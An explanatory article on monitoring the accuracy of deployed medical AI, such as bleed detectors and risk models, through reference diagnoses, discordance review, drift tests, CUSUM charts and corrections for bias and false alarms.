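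Experts can judge a scan more accurately if they have more information than the original radiologist had. For *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model*, two radiologists reviewed 435 head scans together with the patients' records, the course of their illness and their final diagnoses. This took a lot of work for a sample with only 52 bleeds. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) used a less laborious method on 2,960 head scans, combining the original report with one additional reading. It also judged the original reports against this consensus, which favours the reports because they were part of it.

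A biopsy result is based on tissue rather than on someone's reading of an image, but it can still be misleading. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Determining Radiology–Pathology Concordance and Management Recommendations*, breast radiologists judged five of 244 biopsy results (2.0%) inconsistent with what they had seen on the scan. Such a mismatch sometimes means that the needle missed the lesion.

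The larger problem is verification bias, which arises because doctors biopsy only patients they suspect of having disease. Suppose software flags 80 of 100 cancers, and all 80 patients have a biopsy. Of the 20 patients whose cancer it missed, five have a biopsy for some other reason. The biopsy records will then contain 85 cancers, 80 of them flagged, so the measured sensitivity will be 94% when the true sensitivity is 80%.

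### Reports written with the output in view

A radiologist who accepts a model's wrong output writes it into the report. Anyone who later compares the report with the output will see that they agree and count the error as a success. This is called incorporation bias, and it means that auditors using this method, the most common one, cannot detect automation bias.

It can also hide a decline. Suppose the sensitivity of the imaginary bleed detector falls from 90% to 80% in an emergency department that sees 300 bleeds a month. Radiologists who read the scans without the software might find 70% of the bleeds it misses, and those who have seen its output might find 40%, roughly as in the English mammography experiment. The table assumes both groups confirm every bleed the detector flags.

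| | True sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity, reports written without the output | Apparent sensitivity, reports written with the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| After the fall | 80% | 85% | 91% |

If the hospital checks the detector against reports by radiologists who saw its output, the detector still appears to find 91% of bleeds after its sensitivity falls. That is slightly more than its maker measured when it was working properly, and the apparent fall is only half as large as the real one. False positives can also make the detector look more accurate than it is. If radiologists wrongly accept ten of its 70 false flags, the hospital will count 280 of 340 flags as correct instead of 270, and the positive predictive value will appear to be 82% instead of 79%.

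When the true diagnosis is late or missing, the most reliable way to measure accuracy is to have a specialist reread a sample of scans without seeing the system's output. Rereading takes specialists' time, so hospitals have looked for ways to limit it to the cases most likely to contain errors.

### Reviewing disagreements

The usual method is discordance review, in which a person examines only the cases where the software's output and the clinician's report disagree. *Monitoring AI Performance After Deployment* (Maehara, 2025) describes such a system for software that detects pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. A program collects the software's results and the radiologists' reports, a language model converts each report into a structured answer, and an algorithm compares the answers with the results. Staff use a dashboard to interpret the data and open individual cases.

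*Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*, by Carey, describes how Rohren and colleagues tried a similar method on 332,809 head scans from 37 US radiology practices. Aidoc's bleed detector had flagged 13,569 of the scans. Radiologists who could not see its output reread 200 of these, chosen at random. The detector and the original report agreed on 120 and appeared to disagree on 80. Of the 80, seven were real bleeds that the original radiologist had missed, one was a mistake by the language model that read the reports, and the other 72 were false positives. Using the reports alone would have put the share of correct flags at 60%, but it was about 64%.

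Discordance review can reveal patterns that a hospital could act on. *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection* reports that most of the seven bleeds radiologists had missed came from night shifts in emergency rooms, and that the odds of a false positive were about seven times as high on Philips scanners as on GE scanners. Rereading the scans also turned up one report in which the radiologist had deferred to a wrong flag, an error that a list of disagreements would not have included. Because the detector had flagged all 200 scans, the review could not show how many bleeds the detector had missed.

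To find errors that the software and the radiologist share, a hospital has to check some cases on which they agree. In the example with 1,000 emergency scans, the detector finds no bleed in 648 scans that radiologists who have seen its output also consider clear, but 18 of these do show a bleed. If a specialist rereads 100 of the 648 at random, about three will show a bleed, which suggests a total of 19. This is only a rough estimate, because three in 100 is compatible with any total from four to 55. Pettet, West and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, drew a random sample from all the urgent adult head scans that 44 British hospitals had sent to a teleradiology company, so they did not have to depend on disagreements.

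The overall rate of agreement is a poor substitute for either kind of review because, like overall accuracy, it can stay high when disease is rare even if the software misses many cases. Respiratory Therapy describes a study of more than 32,000 lung scans in which software and radiologists agreed 97.8% of the time, although the software missed 15% of the confirmed clots. For the bleed detector at 5% prevalence, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would lower agreement by at most half a percentage point.

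### Language models that read the reports

Language models can compare every output of the monitored system with the radiologist's report, whereas people checking by hand can compare only a few, but the language models introduce errors of their own.

In the Aidoc study, ChatGPT-4 Turbo interpreted 199 of the 200 reports correctly, after the researchers refined its instructions on more than 1,000 others. The model received only the "impression", the summary at the end of a report, so it missed one bleed that the radiologist had described elsewhere. *Cross-Institutional Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiology Diagnosis Extraction* (2025) tested one set of instructions at six institutions, each with 100 reports in each of five categories. According to Klenske, the best of eight models at one site was right about 95% of the time, though pneumonia was harder because radiologists describe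 it in less definite terms.

Results were much worse in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025). Nine language models read the impressions for 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals, after a commercial bleed detector had processed the scans. Llama 3.3, one of the two best models, recognised 85% of the reported bleeds and correctly cleared 72% of the reports without one. The models often mistook bleeding in the scalp for bleeding inside the skull because their instructions did not explain how to classify it. These figures understate the models' usual accuracy because the researchers tested them mainly on reports that disagreed with the detector, though those are the reports that matter in a discordance review.

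Even labels that are 95% accurate can be too inaccurate for measuring sensitivity when disease is rare. Suppose a language model labels 95% of reports correctly, whether or not they describe a bleed, and 50 of 1,000 clinic patients have one. The model will label about 95 reports as positive, and about half of those labels will be wrong. If the bleed detector flags 90% of the real bleeds but only 10% of the scans wrongly labeled as positive, its apparent sensitivity will be 50%. A person who reviewed its 48 apparent misses would find only about five real ones. With 99.5% label accuracy, the apparent sensitivity would be 83%, still below the true 90%.

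The language models in these studies are now old, and current ones would probably misread fewer reports, but they still can't supply information that the radiologist left out. Two radiologists on Flanders's team read 1,726 of the impressions and could not tell from 236 of them (14%) whether the patient had a fresh bleed. Some contained little more than a note that nothing had changed since the previous scan. The team excluded these reports, which is reasonable for testing language models but could make a bleed detector look more accurate than it is, because scans that are hard to describe are probably also hard to classify.

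The choice of language model also affects the result. Flanders and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the detector's outputs and the extracted diagnoses when GPT-4o alone read the reports, and 0.57 when a majority of nine models decided (1 would be perfect agreement). They consider the combination more reliable, but closer agreement with the detector doesn't prove that the extracted diagnoses are more accurate. A hospital that replaces its language model could mistake the effect for a change in the detector. It can avoid this by running the new model on last year's reports before comparing the two years.

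Hospitals also need to test a method developed elsewhere on their own reports. In *Real World Performance Evaluation*, Chavoshi, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) used 400 labelled head-scan reports to write instructions for GPT-4o, tested the instructions on 100 other reports, and then applied them to a year's worth, 52,719 in all. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) makes its whole method public, including German definitions for each type of finding, but not the reports, which could not be published because they contain patients' information.

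### The Assess-AI registry

The American College of Radiology (ACR), the professional body for US radiologists, offers discordance review as a service. Hospitals that join its Assess-AI registry submit the software's results, the text of radiologists' reports, patients' demographics and details of each scan, after removing all identifying information except the date. A language model reads each report and answers "positive" or "negative" to a question such as whether the radiologist reports a haemorrhage. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* call these answers "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked them, and acknowledge that language models can invent findings or be overconfident.

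The registry calculates how often the answers match the software's results and compares that rate with the rates at similar hospitals and nationwide. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) recommends that hospitals review these rates every month. If agreement drops, staff can filter the cases by scanner and software version to see whether an upgrade explains the drop. They can then use a program on the hospital's own computers to open a case where the two disagree, view the scan, report and software output side by side, and decide whether the report or the software was wrong. By 2026 the registry covered 12 uses, including bleeding in the skull, pulmonary embolism and broken bones in the neck, according to ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026). Fees range from $1,500 to $12,500 depending on the number of sites and radiologists, plus $500 for hospitals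 new to the college's registries.

A hospital could not produce a national comparison by itself. If a product agrees with radiologists on 97% of scans at most hospitals and 92% at one, the difference needs an explanation, even though neither figure measures accuracy. The cause may be harmless, such as sicker patients or a different style of reporting. A high rate is less informative, because it can mean that the software is accurate or that radiologists rarely question it. If radiologists across the country defer to the same product, the national average will be high too.

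The example question also allows only a yes or no, even when a report is inconclusive. If inconclusive reports are as common as they were among those Flanders's team read, forcing a yes or no will create many apparent disagreements that do not reflect errors, as well as some false agreements.

### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose a hospital decides to pay for proper reference diagnoses and wants to know whether its bleed detector's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of finding a change in either direction when there is none (a two-sided test), and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. These two choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of patients with the disease:

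n = [1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.20)]² ÷ (0.90 − 0.80)² ≈ 86

Among 86 patients with a bleed, the detector should miss about nine if its sensitivity is unchanged and about 17 if it has fallen to 80%. Finding 86 such patients is difficult because nobody knows in advance which scans show a bleed.

| Share of patients with the disease | Scans needed | Reading time at five minutes a scan |
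|---|---|---|
| 30% (emergency department) | About 290 | 24 hours |
| 5% (clinic) | About 1,700 | 143 hours |
| 0.6% (close to the rate in cancer screening) | Over 14,000 | Almost 1,200 hours |

A clinic that performs 100 scans a month would need 17 months to collect enough patients with the disease, and the manufacturer may well have updated the software by then. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, takes about 316 patients with the disease, nearly four times as many. The formula also treats the original 90% as certain. If a hospital measures the starting value itself instead of relying on the manufacturer's, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 199 patients with the disease before the suspected change and another 199 after it. To get separate answers for two scanners, the hospital needs that many patients for each.

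Published evaluations are often smaller than this. The scanner-integrated detector missed one of 52 bleeds, a sensitivity of 98.1%. The 95% confidence interval extends down to about 90%, so a hospital with that result could not rule out that the detector misses one bleed in ten.

Using routine reports to find the 86 patients would save time but would leave out the bleeds that radiologists overlooked. Those bleeds are probably harder to detect than average, and the software is likely to miss many of them too. Leaving them out would make its sensitivity look too high, for the same reason as in the biopsy example.

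### How treatment hides accuracy

A model that predicts deterioration is harder to assess than one that detects bleeds on scans, because its warnings are supposed to change the outcome it predicts. Suppose it flags 200 patients, of whom 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment, so its positive predictive value is 50%. If doctors respond to the warnings and prevent 40 of those deteriorations, the hospital's records will show only 60 among the 200 flagged patients. The positive predictive value will then appear to be 30%, although the model is as good as before. If doctors became better at treating these patients, the apparent value would fall further, and a monitoring team might recommend switching off a model that was helping to prevent deterioration.

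Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that patients classified as low-risk can produce the opposite error. A doctor who is worried about an unflagged patient may treat them anyway and prevent the deterioration that would have revealed the model's mistake. The share of unflagged patients who stay well will then overstate how accurately the model identifies low-risk patients.

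The outcomes of patients who did not receive the extra treatment show what would have happened without it, but counting only these patients makes overall measures such as the AUC misleading, because the model rated most of them low-risk. A hospital could correct for this by giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble those usually treated. If only one in ten high-risk patients goes untreated, for example, that patient would count as ten. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) are sceptical of this method, because the right weights change as doctors gain or lose trust in the model, and a few patients with very large weights can dominate the result.

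One proposed method compares untreated patients only with others who had the same predicted risk. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, the hospital checks whether about 20% of the untreated ones deteriorated, and whether that share changes over time. The small number of untreated high-risk patients affects only how long the hospital needs to collect enough of them. The method works if either of two assumptions holds.

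One assumption is conditional exchangeability, which means that among patients with the same predicted risk, those who were treated and those who were not were equally likely to deteriorate without treatment. This would be true if doctors decided whom to treat from the score alone. If they also consider something the hospital records, such as age, the hospital can compare patients who match on that too. The assumption fails if doctors treat patients because of signs of illness that nobody records, as experienced doctors surely do.

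Alternatively, doctors' selection of patients may bias the measured risk by the same amount throughout. Suppose 20% of patients with a certain score would deteriorate without treatment, but doctors treat the sickest-looking ones, so only 15% of the untreated patients deteriorate. If the hospital's figure later rises from 15% to 25% and the bias has stayed the same, the true risk has risen to 30%. Both of the hospital's figures are five percentage points too low, but the ten-point increase is correct, which is enough to show that the model has become inaccurate.

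This assumption is more plausible over a few months than over several years. In studies of TREWS, a sepsis alert that led doctors to order antibiotics sooner, doctors responded more or less readily depending on their earlier experience with the alert. If doctors get better at choosing the sickest patients to treat, those left untreated at a given score will be healthier than before, and the model will appear to overestimate risk even though it hasn't changed. If doctors trust the model enough to treat nearly everyone it flags, hardly any untreated high-risk patients remain to check its predictions against. In simulations, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues found that excessive trust in a model may delay the discovery that it has deteriorated.

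When they applied their method to past records of a model that predicts nausea after surgery, it did raise an alarm on data from the COVID-19 pandemic. A continually retrained version of the model stayed well calibrated. They caution that a hospital that updates its model this way must keep the data it uses for updating separate from the data it uses for monitoring.

Assigning treatment at random would remove the need to guess how doctors choose whom to treat. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues consider a model that predicts whether patients will have to return to hospital within 30 days of going home. A hospital could randomly assign some patients to a follow-up appointment after five days and others to none. The two groups would then differ only by chance. Random assignment is probably acceptable for an appointment of uncertain benefit, but not for antibiotics in suspected sepsis, so hospitals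 are least able to use it where a failing model would do the most harm.

The same researchers also show that a hospital must decide what counts as a failure. It could require that the share of correct predictions stay above a threshold for all patients together, or for each of several groups. The strictest rule is that predictions must not be too extreme for any group, even one nobody defined in advance. Stricter rules can reveal a problem sooner, but an alarm may concern a very small group or a fault the model had from the start.

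### Correcting many unchecked cases with a few checked ones

Hospitals that can afford only a few hundred good reference diagnoses can combine them with thousands of cheap ones. The method is called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a language model has read the reports for 5,000 scans, and a comparison with its answers suggests that the software was wrong on 8% of them. Specialists who can't see the output then reread another 300 scans, chosen at random. For these 300, the language model's answers suggest an error rate of 9%, but the specialists find that it is 12%. The cheap method was three percentage points too low on the checked scans, so the hospital adds three points to the estimate for the unchecked ones:

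corrected error rate = 8% + (12% − 9%) = 11%

The combined estimate is more precise than the specialists' 12% alone. With 300 scans, the 12% has a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points. Suppose the specialists found 36 errors and the language model's answers indicated 27, with 24 in common. The corrected figure of 11% then has a margin of about 2.6 points. To achieve that with specialists alone, the hospital would have to pay them to reread almost 600 scans.

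The saving depends on how well the cheap answers match the specialists'. If they were no better than guesses, the correction would add more noise than it removed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by multiplying both of the cheap estimates by an adjustable weight. With a weight of one half, the estimate is 4% + (12% − 4.5%) = 11.5%, and with a weight of zero it is the specialists' 12%. The weight can change over time, as long as each new value depends only on earlier data.

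Zhang and colleagues also use the corrected estimates to decide when to raise an alarm, with a guaranteed limit on the chance of ever raising a false one. The guarantee doesn't depend on how accurate the automated answers are, so it holds even if a hospital doesn't know how well a language model reads its reports. But it applies to the average error since monitoring began, so a long period of good performance can delay the alarm, as it did with the running average of failures at Mayo. They tested the method on image classification, language models and telecommunications, not on hospital data.

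The correction can't remove errors in the specialists' own diagnoses, and it works only if the checked scans represent the others. If a hospital used the disagreements it already reviews as its 300 scans, the correction would be much too large, because those cases contain far more errors than ordinary scans. A purely random sample includes few patients with a rare disease. At 5% prevalence, 300 scans are enough for a useful estimate of the overall error rate, but they contain only about 15 bleeds, too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity. The hospital can ask specialists to reread a larger share of the flagged scans and of those with a reported bleed, as long as it gives these scans less weight in the calculation to make up for choosing them more often.

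## How do statistical methods detect that a system has changed?

A hospital can use statistical tests to check whether the data have changed and whether accuracy has fallen while a system is in use. Only the accuracy test requires reference diagnoses. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals should test for each change separately and state the risk of error, instead of relying on occasional manual checks.

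Each test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing of interest has happened. For the data, it is that the inputs X have the same distribution as before:

P_before(X) = P_now(X)

For accuracy, it is that any fall has stayed within a tolerance:

M_before − M_now ≤ τ

Here M is a measure such as sensitivity, and τ is the largest drop in M that the hospital will accept. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false alarm, and failing to reject a false one is a missed change.

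Only the accuracy test has a tolerance for small changes. The data test checks whether two distributions are identical. In a hospital they almost never are, so with enough patients the test will detect differences too small to matter.

The hospital can also test accuracy against a fixed minimum. If sensitivity falls from 95% to 87%, a test that allows a drop of five percentage points should eventually raise an alarm, but a test against a minimum of 85% should not. Dolin and colleagues describe both tests and leave the choice of threshold to clinical judgement.

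### Comparing one variable at a time

For a numerical variable such as age, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every age, the hospital works out what share of last year's patients were younger and what share of this month's are. The test statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two shares. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test signals a change when

D > 1.36 × √[(n₀ + n₁) ÷ (n₀ × n₁)]

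where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of patients in the two samples. Suppose 40% of last year's patients were under 60, 50% of this month's are, and the gap is smaller at every other age, so D is 0.10. With 500 patients in each sample the threshold is 0.086, and the test signals a change. With 100 in each it is 0.19, and the same gap passes unnoticed. With 50,000 in each, a gap of one percentage point is enough.

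The chi-squared test does the same job for categories. Suppose three scanners produced 50%, 30% and 20% of last year's scans. Of this month's 1,000 scans, they should have produced 500, 300 and 200, but they produced 450, 330 and 220. For each scanner, the hospital squares the difference, divides by the expected number and adds up the results:

50² ÷ 500 + 30² ÷ 300 + 20² ÷ 200 = 5 + 3 + 2 = 10

With three categories, chance alone pushes this sum above 5.99 only 5% of the time, so the mix of scanners has probably changed.

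Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. If p and q are a category's old and new shares, and m is the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ p log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q ÷ m)

The divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It is about 0.002 for the scanner shares above, which is hard to interpret until the hospital knows how large a divergence chance alone would produce.

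Dolin and colleagues recommend a permutation test for that comparison, whichever measure of distance is used. The hospital pools the old and new cases, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the divergence, repeating this about 1,000 times. If only 20 of the shuffled splits give a divergence at least as large as the real one, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing has changed) is 0.02, and the test signals a change.

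### Comparing whole images

These tests don't work well on images, because a single pixel means little and a scan has too many to test one by one. Monitoring software therefore starts by running each image through a neural network that reduces it to a few hundred numbers, called features, which describe its general appearance. The network doesn't have to be part of the monitored system, so a hospital can do this even when the vendor reveals nothing about its model.

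The hospital can then compare the two sets of features by maximum mean discrepancy. A function called a kernel scores the similarity of any two images, and the squared discrepancy is

average similarity among old images + average similarity among new images − 2 × average similarity between old and new

One method measures the average similarity between two old images, between two new images, and between an old image and a new one. It adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third. If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If they are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the result is 0.12. A permutation test then checks whether 0.12 is larger than chance would be likely to produce.

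The same calculation works on the system's outputs. A chest X-ray model that returns 14 probabilities gives 14 numbers per patient to compare. This version is mostly insensitive to changes in the images that don't affect the model's answers.

### Drift tests on hospital data

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large test of these methods. The researchers used a model for detecting 14 findings and 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, taken before and during the first wave of COVID-19 (2016 to 2020). They repeatedly compared 500 images from one period with 500 from a later one. A test that combined image features with the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the model's AUC hardly changed.

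The steady AUC is weaker evidence of stable performance than it appears, because it averaged the results for all 14 findings and a program extracted the reference diagnoses from the radiologists' reports. When Kore and colleagues simulated other changes, accuracy on individual findings changed more than the averages did, but it was also much noisier.

Those simulations replaced part of a representative sample with patients from one group. With 4,000 images in each sample, the test detected the change when 5% of the sample was replaced with patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients aged 65 or over, 30% had to be replaced. Part of the reason may be that young patients were rare. Replacing 5% raised their share from 6% to about 11%, while replacing 30% raised the older group's share from 62% to about 73%. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the test was better at detecting extra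 inpatients, the most common type of patient, than extra outpatients.

Sample size mattered just as much. With 4,000 images, the test detected an increase in male patients once additional men made up 40% of the sample, but with 500 images it never detected the increase. A large radiology department may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one needs months.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) also measured how the detected changes affected accuracy. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. Their monitor applied maximum mean discrepancy to the model's outputs. It detected differences between academic and community hospitals, between age groups, and between patients admitted from nursing homes and others. It also detected changes in how often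 one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP (used in heart failure) and D-dimer (used to rule out clots). It found no shift between the sexes or when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage.

Some of the detected changes coincided with large drops in the model's performance. The AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease after the blood-test changes, and by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change. These figures are probably less certain than their small error margins suggest, because the margins come from retraining the model five times and don't account for the small number of patients in some groups. Testing over the whole period detected no shift from COVID-19, but a 14-day moving window detected one in April 2020. Updating the model when the monitor detected a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals.

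Both studies replayed stored data, so neither shows whether hospital staff would have responded to the alarms in time. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* shows that a drift test can pick out changes that matter, but the researchers could tell which changes mattered only because they knew which patients had died.

### The cumulative sum chart

Once a hospital has a steady supply of reference diagnoses, it can monitor accuracy directly. The simplest control chart plots the number of errors each month and sets a limit three standard deviations above the average. With 100 audited cases a month and a 10% error rate, the average is 10, the standard deviation is 3 and the limit is 19. If the error rate rises to 15%, the count will exceed 19 in only about one month in ten. The chart compares each month with the limit separately, so a run of slightly high counts doesn't trigger an alarm.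 For the same reason, Cook and colleagues' charts of weekly runs at Mayo are better suited to sudden failures than slow ones.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence of a change case by case. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for yes-or-no outcomes, which in that paper are surgical complications. To use it, a hospital chooses an acceptable error rate, here 10%, and an unacceptable one, here 20%.

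An error is twice as likely at the higher rate, since 0.20 ÷ 0.10 = 2. A correct result is slightly less likely, since 0.80 ÷ 0.90 = 0.89. Multiplying these ratios over a series of cases shows how much better the higher rate explains the series. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

- for each error, add ln(2) = 0.693
- for each correct case, subtract 0.118, because ln(0.89) = −0.118
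- if the total falls below zero, reset it to zero
- raise an alarm when the total reaches 3

A total of 3 means that the recent cases are about 20 times as likely at a 20% error rate as at 10%, because e³ ≈ 20. Here is a short run with an unusual number of errors:

| Case | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0 |
| 2 | Error | 0.69 |
| 3 | Correct | 0.58 |
| 4 | Error | 1.27 |
| 5 | Error | 1.96 |
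| 6 | Correct | 1.84 |
| 7 | Correct | 1.73 |
| 8 | Error | 2.42 |
| 9 | Error | 3.11 (alarm) |

About six correct cases cancel one error, so the total tends to climb once the error rate passes 14.5%. The reset to zero prevents a long run of correct cases from offsetting later errors. Without the reset, 100 correct cases in a row would take the total to −11.8, and the next 17 errors would only bring it back to about zero.

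The alarm level determines how quickly the chart signals a change and how often it gives a false alarm. The figures below are averages for a chart that starts at zero.

| Alarm level | Cases until an alarm, if the error rate is 20% | Cases between false alarms, if it is still 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53 | 640 |
| 4 | 75 | 1,900 |
| 5 | 97 | 5,400 |

Raising the level by one adds 22 cases to the delay and makes false alarms about a third as frequent. This trade-off suits a busy hospital. Suppose the chart follows only patients with a bleed. An error is then a missed bleed, and a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20% is a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. The imaginary emergency department sees 300 bleeds a month. At level 3, its chart would detect the fall in about five days but give a false alarm every two months. At level 5, it would detect the fall in about ten days and give a false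 alarm every year and a half. A clinic with five bleeds a month would need more than ten months to detect the same fall, even at level 3.

These delays assume that every bleed has a reliable reference diagnosis as soon as it occurs. If the department relies on reports by radiologists who have seen the software's output, the apparent miss rate rises only from about 4% to 9%, as in the previous section's example. That is still below the chart's acceptable rate of 10%, so the chart would probably not signal even though the software was missing one bleed in five. A hospital with no better reference must set the chart's two error rates from its own apparent miss rates.

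Rare errors make it harder to choose an alarm level. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used the chart to track newborns in poor condition five minutes after birth, at a hospital where this happened to 0.6% of first-time mothers' babies. On average, an alarm level of 1 would detect a rise to 0.9% after 710 births and give a false alarm every 1,730 births. A level of 1.5 would increase these figures to 1,300 and 4,420. They chose the lower level because they thought missing a deterioration was worse than a false alarm. In 2005, their charts for first-time and other mothers raised a total of four alarms. Chance alone would produce between one and two a year at those settings, so the alarms justified an investigation but did not prove that care had worsened.

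A risk-adjusted version of the chart can also allow for difficult cases by making the weight depend on the chance of an error expected for each patient. If the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of an error, an error on an easy scan with an expected error rate of 5% adds 0.64, while an error on a hard scan with a rate of 30% adds 0.43. A month of unusually hard scans is then less likely to set off an alarm. The adjustment depends on having a model that predicts difficulty accurately, and Sibanda and Sibanda abandoned theirs because it fitted the data poorly.

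### Monitoring two products at two NHS trusts

When no reference diagnoses exist, the same chart can track a system's outputs. It then shows whether the software has begun to report a finding more or less often, but not whether the software is right. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried this on two commercial chest X-ray products at two British hospital trusts. The team includes staff of the company behind the monitoring platform. They ran 898 stored X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other, and each trust processed its own images and shared only summary figures.

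Each finding had two charts, one to detect a doubling of the odds of a positive result and the other to detect a halving, both adjusted for age and sex. Most findings stayed stable. One product began to report a type of lung opacity more often and two changes in the aorta less often, and the other began to report more masses in the centre of the chest. Nobody updated either product during the study. The team had selected the X-rays to fill categories such as age and season, so a change in the mix of images could have caused some of the signals.

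A second monitor looked for unusual images and flagged 78 of the 898. The team had set the cut-off to flag just under a tenth of images whatever they looked like, so the count is weak evidence about image quality. The team attributed 66 of the flagged images to faults or other visible causes, most often poor positioning of the patient, followed by implants or devices and image artefacts. A radiology department could reduce the positioning errors without changing the software.

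The third monitor tracked how often eight readers, four at each trust, accepted the software's results over ten sessions. Acceptance held steady at about 72% at one trust and rose from roughly 71% to 83% at the other. The rise could reflect growing automation bias, or the readers could have learned when the software was reliable. Luis and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell which without reference diagnoses. No individual reader's cumulative sum chart crossed the limit.

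In FAMOS, a feasibility study, the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days. The team tried to extract the second trust's data too late, so the results for images and outputs come from only one trust. With the same limit, a hospital that investigated an alarm two months after the event would find the raw data gone.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

Some methods try to estimate accuracy itself without reference diagnoses. The simplest uses the model's probabilities to calculate the chance that each decision is right, then averages these chances to get the expected accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives a scan a 95% probability of a bleed and flags it, that decision has a 95% chance of being right. If it gives another scan a 2% probability and clears it, that decision has a 98% chance of being right.

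| Model's probability of a bleed | Chance that its decision is right | Scans in March | Scans in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 600 | 500 |
| 60% | 60% | 100 | 250 |
| 95% | 95% | 300 | 250 |
| Expected accuracy | | 93% | 88% |

In April, more of the model's predictions had low confidence, and the estimate fell by about five percentage points before any specialist had reread a scan. Guan and colleagues list related signals that a hospital can track without reference diagnoses, including how often the model predicts each diagnosis and how stable its predictions are. More elaborate methods use a second model trained to predict the first one's errors.

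All of this depends on the probabilities remaining accurate. In the earlier sepsis example, patients with a score of 30% had a real risk of 49%, so an accuracy estimate based on those scores would also be wrong.

If only the frequency of disease has changed, a hospital can sometimes correct for it. The bleed detector, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, flags 34% of scans when 30% of patients have a bleed. If the share falls to 26%, the hospital can work backwards:

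prevalence = (0.26 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 20%

On this reading, fewer patients have bleeds and the software is working as before. But the detector would also flag 26% of scans if 30% of patients still had a bleed and its sensitivity had dropped to 63%, so the share of flagged scans can't distinguish between the two cases. The calculation holds only if sensitivity and specificity have not changed, which is what a monitoring team wants to find out.

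No method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can detect a change in the link between findings and disease, because such a change does not alter the inputs or outputs. Suppose the lowered diabetes threshold in the earlier example turns 60 of every 1,000 patients from correctly cleared into missed cases. The model still returns the same probabilities, so its estimated accuracy stays the same, but its real accuracy has dropped by six percentage points.

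The methods can also be weak simply because their predictions are poor. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) trained two models to predict the error of chest X-ray classifiers on individual images. The predictions explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error. They caution that they used a weak version of the method, so this was not a fair test of it. Still, a hospital should check any such estimate against a few hundred reference diagnoses before relying on it. Zhang and colleagues' prediction-powered monitoring, described in the previous section, includes this check.

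### More charts, more false alarms

Hospitals usually run more than one test, so the overall chance of a false alarm is higher than the 5% rate of each test. If a hospital tests 20 unrelated variables and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A hospital group that tests 40 variables in four age groups at three sites every week runs 480 tests a week, and will have about 24 false alarms a week if nothing has changed.

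Real changes then get lost among the false alarms. Suppose two of the 480 tests concern something that has changed, and each has an 80% chance of detecting it. The group can expect 1.6 true alarms and 24 false ones, so only about 6% of its alarms will be right. The same arithmetic applies to a bleed detector in a clinic where bleeds are rare.

Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their four signals may have been due to chance. They set each chart's chance of a false alarm at about 5% and did not correct for the number of charts. If the two products covered 40 findings between them, that would mean 80 charts and four false alarms on average, as many as the signals the study found. Kore and colleagues did not correct for repeated tests either.

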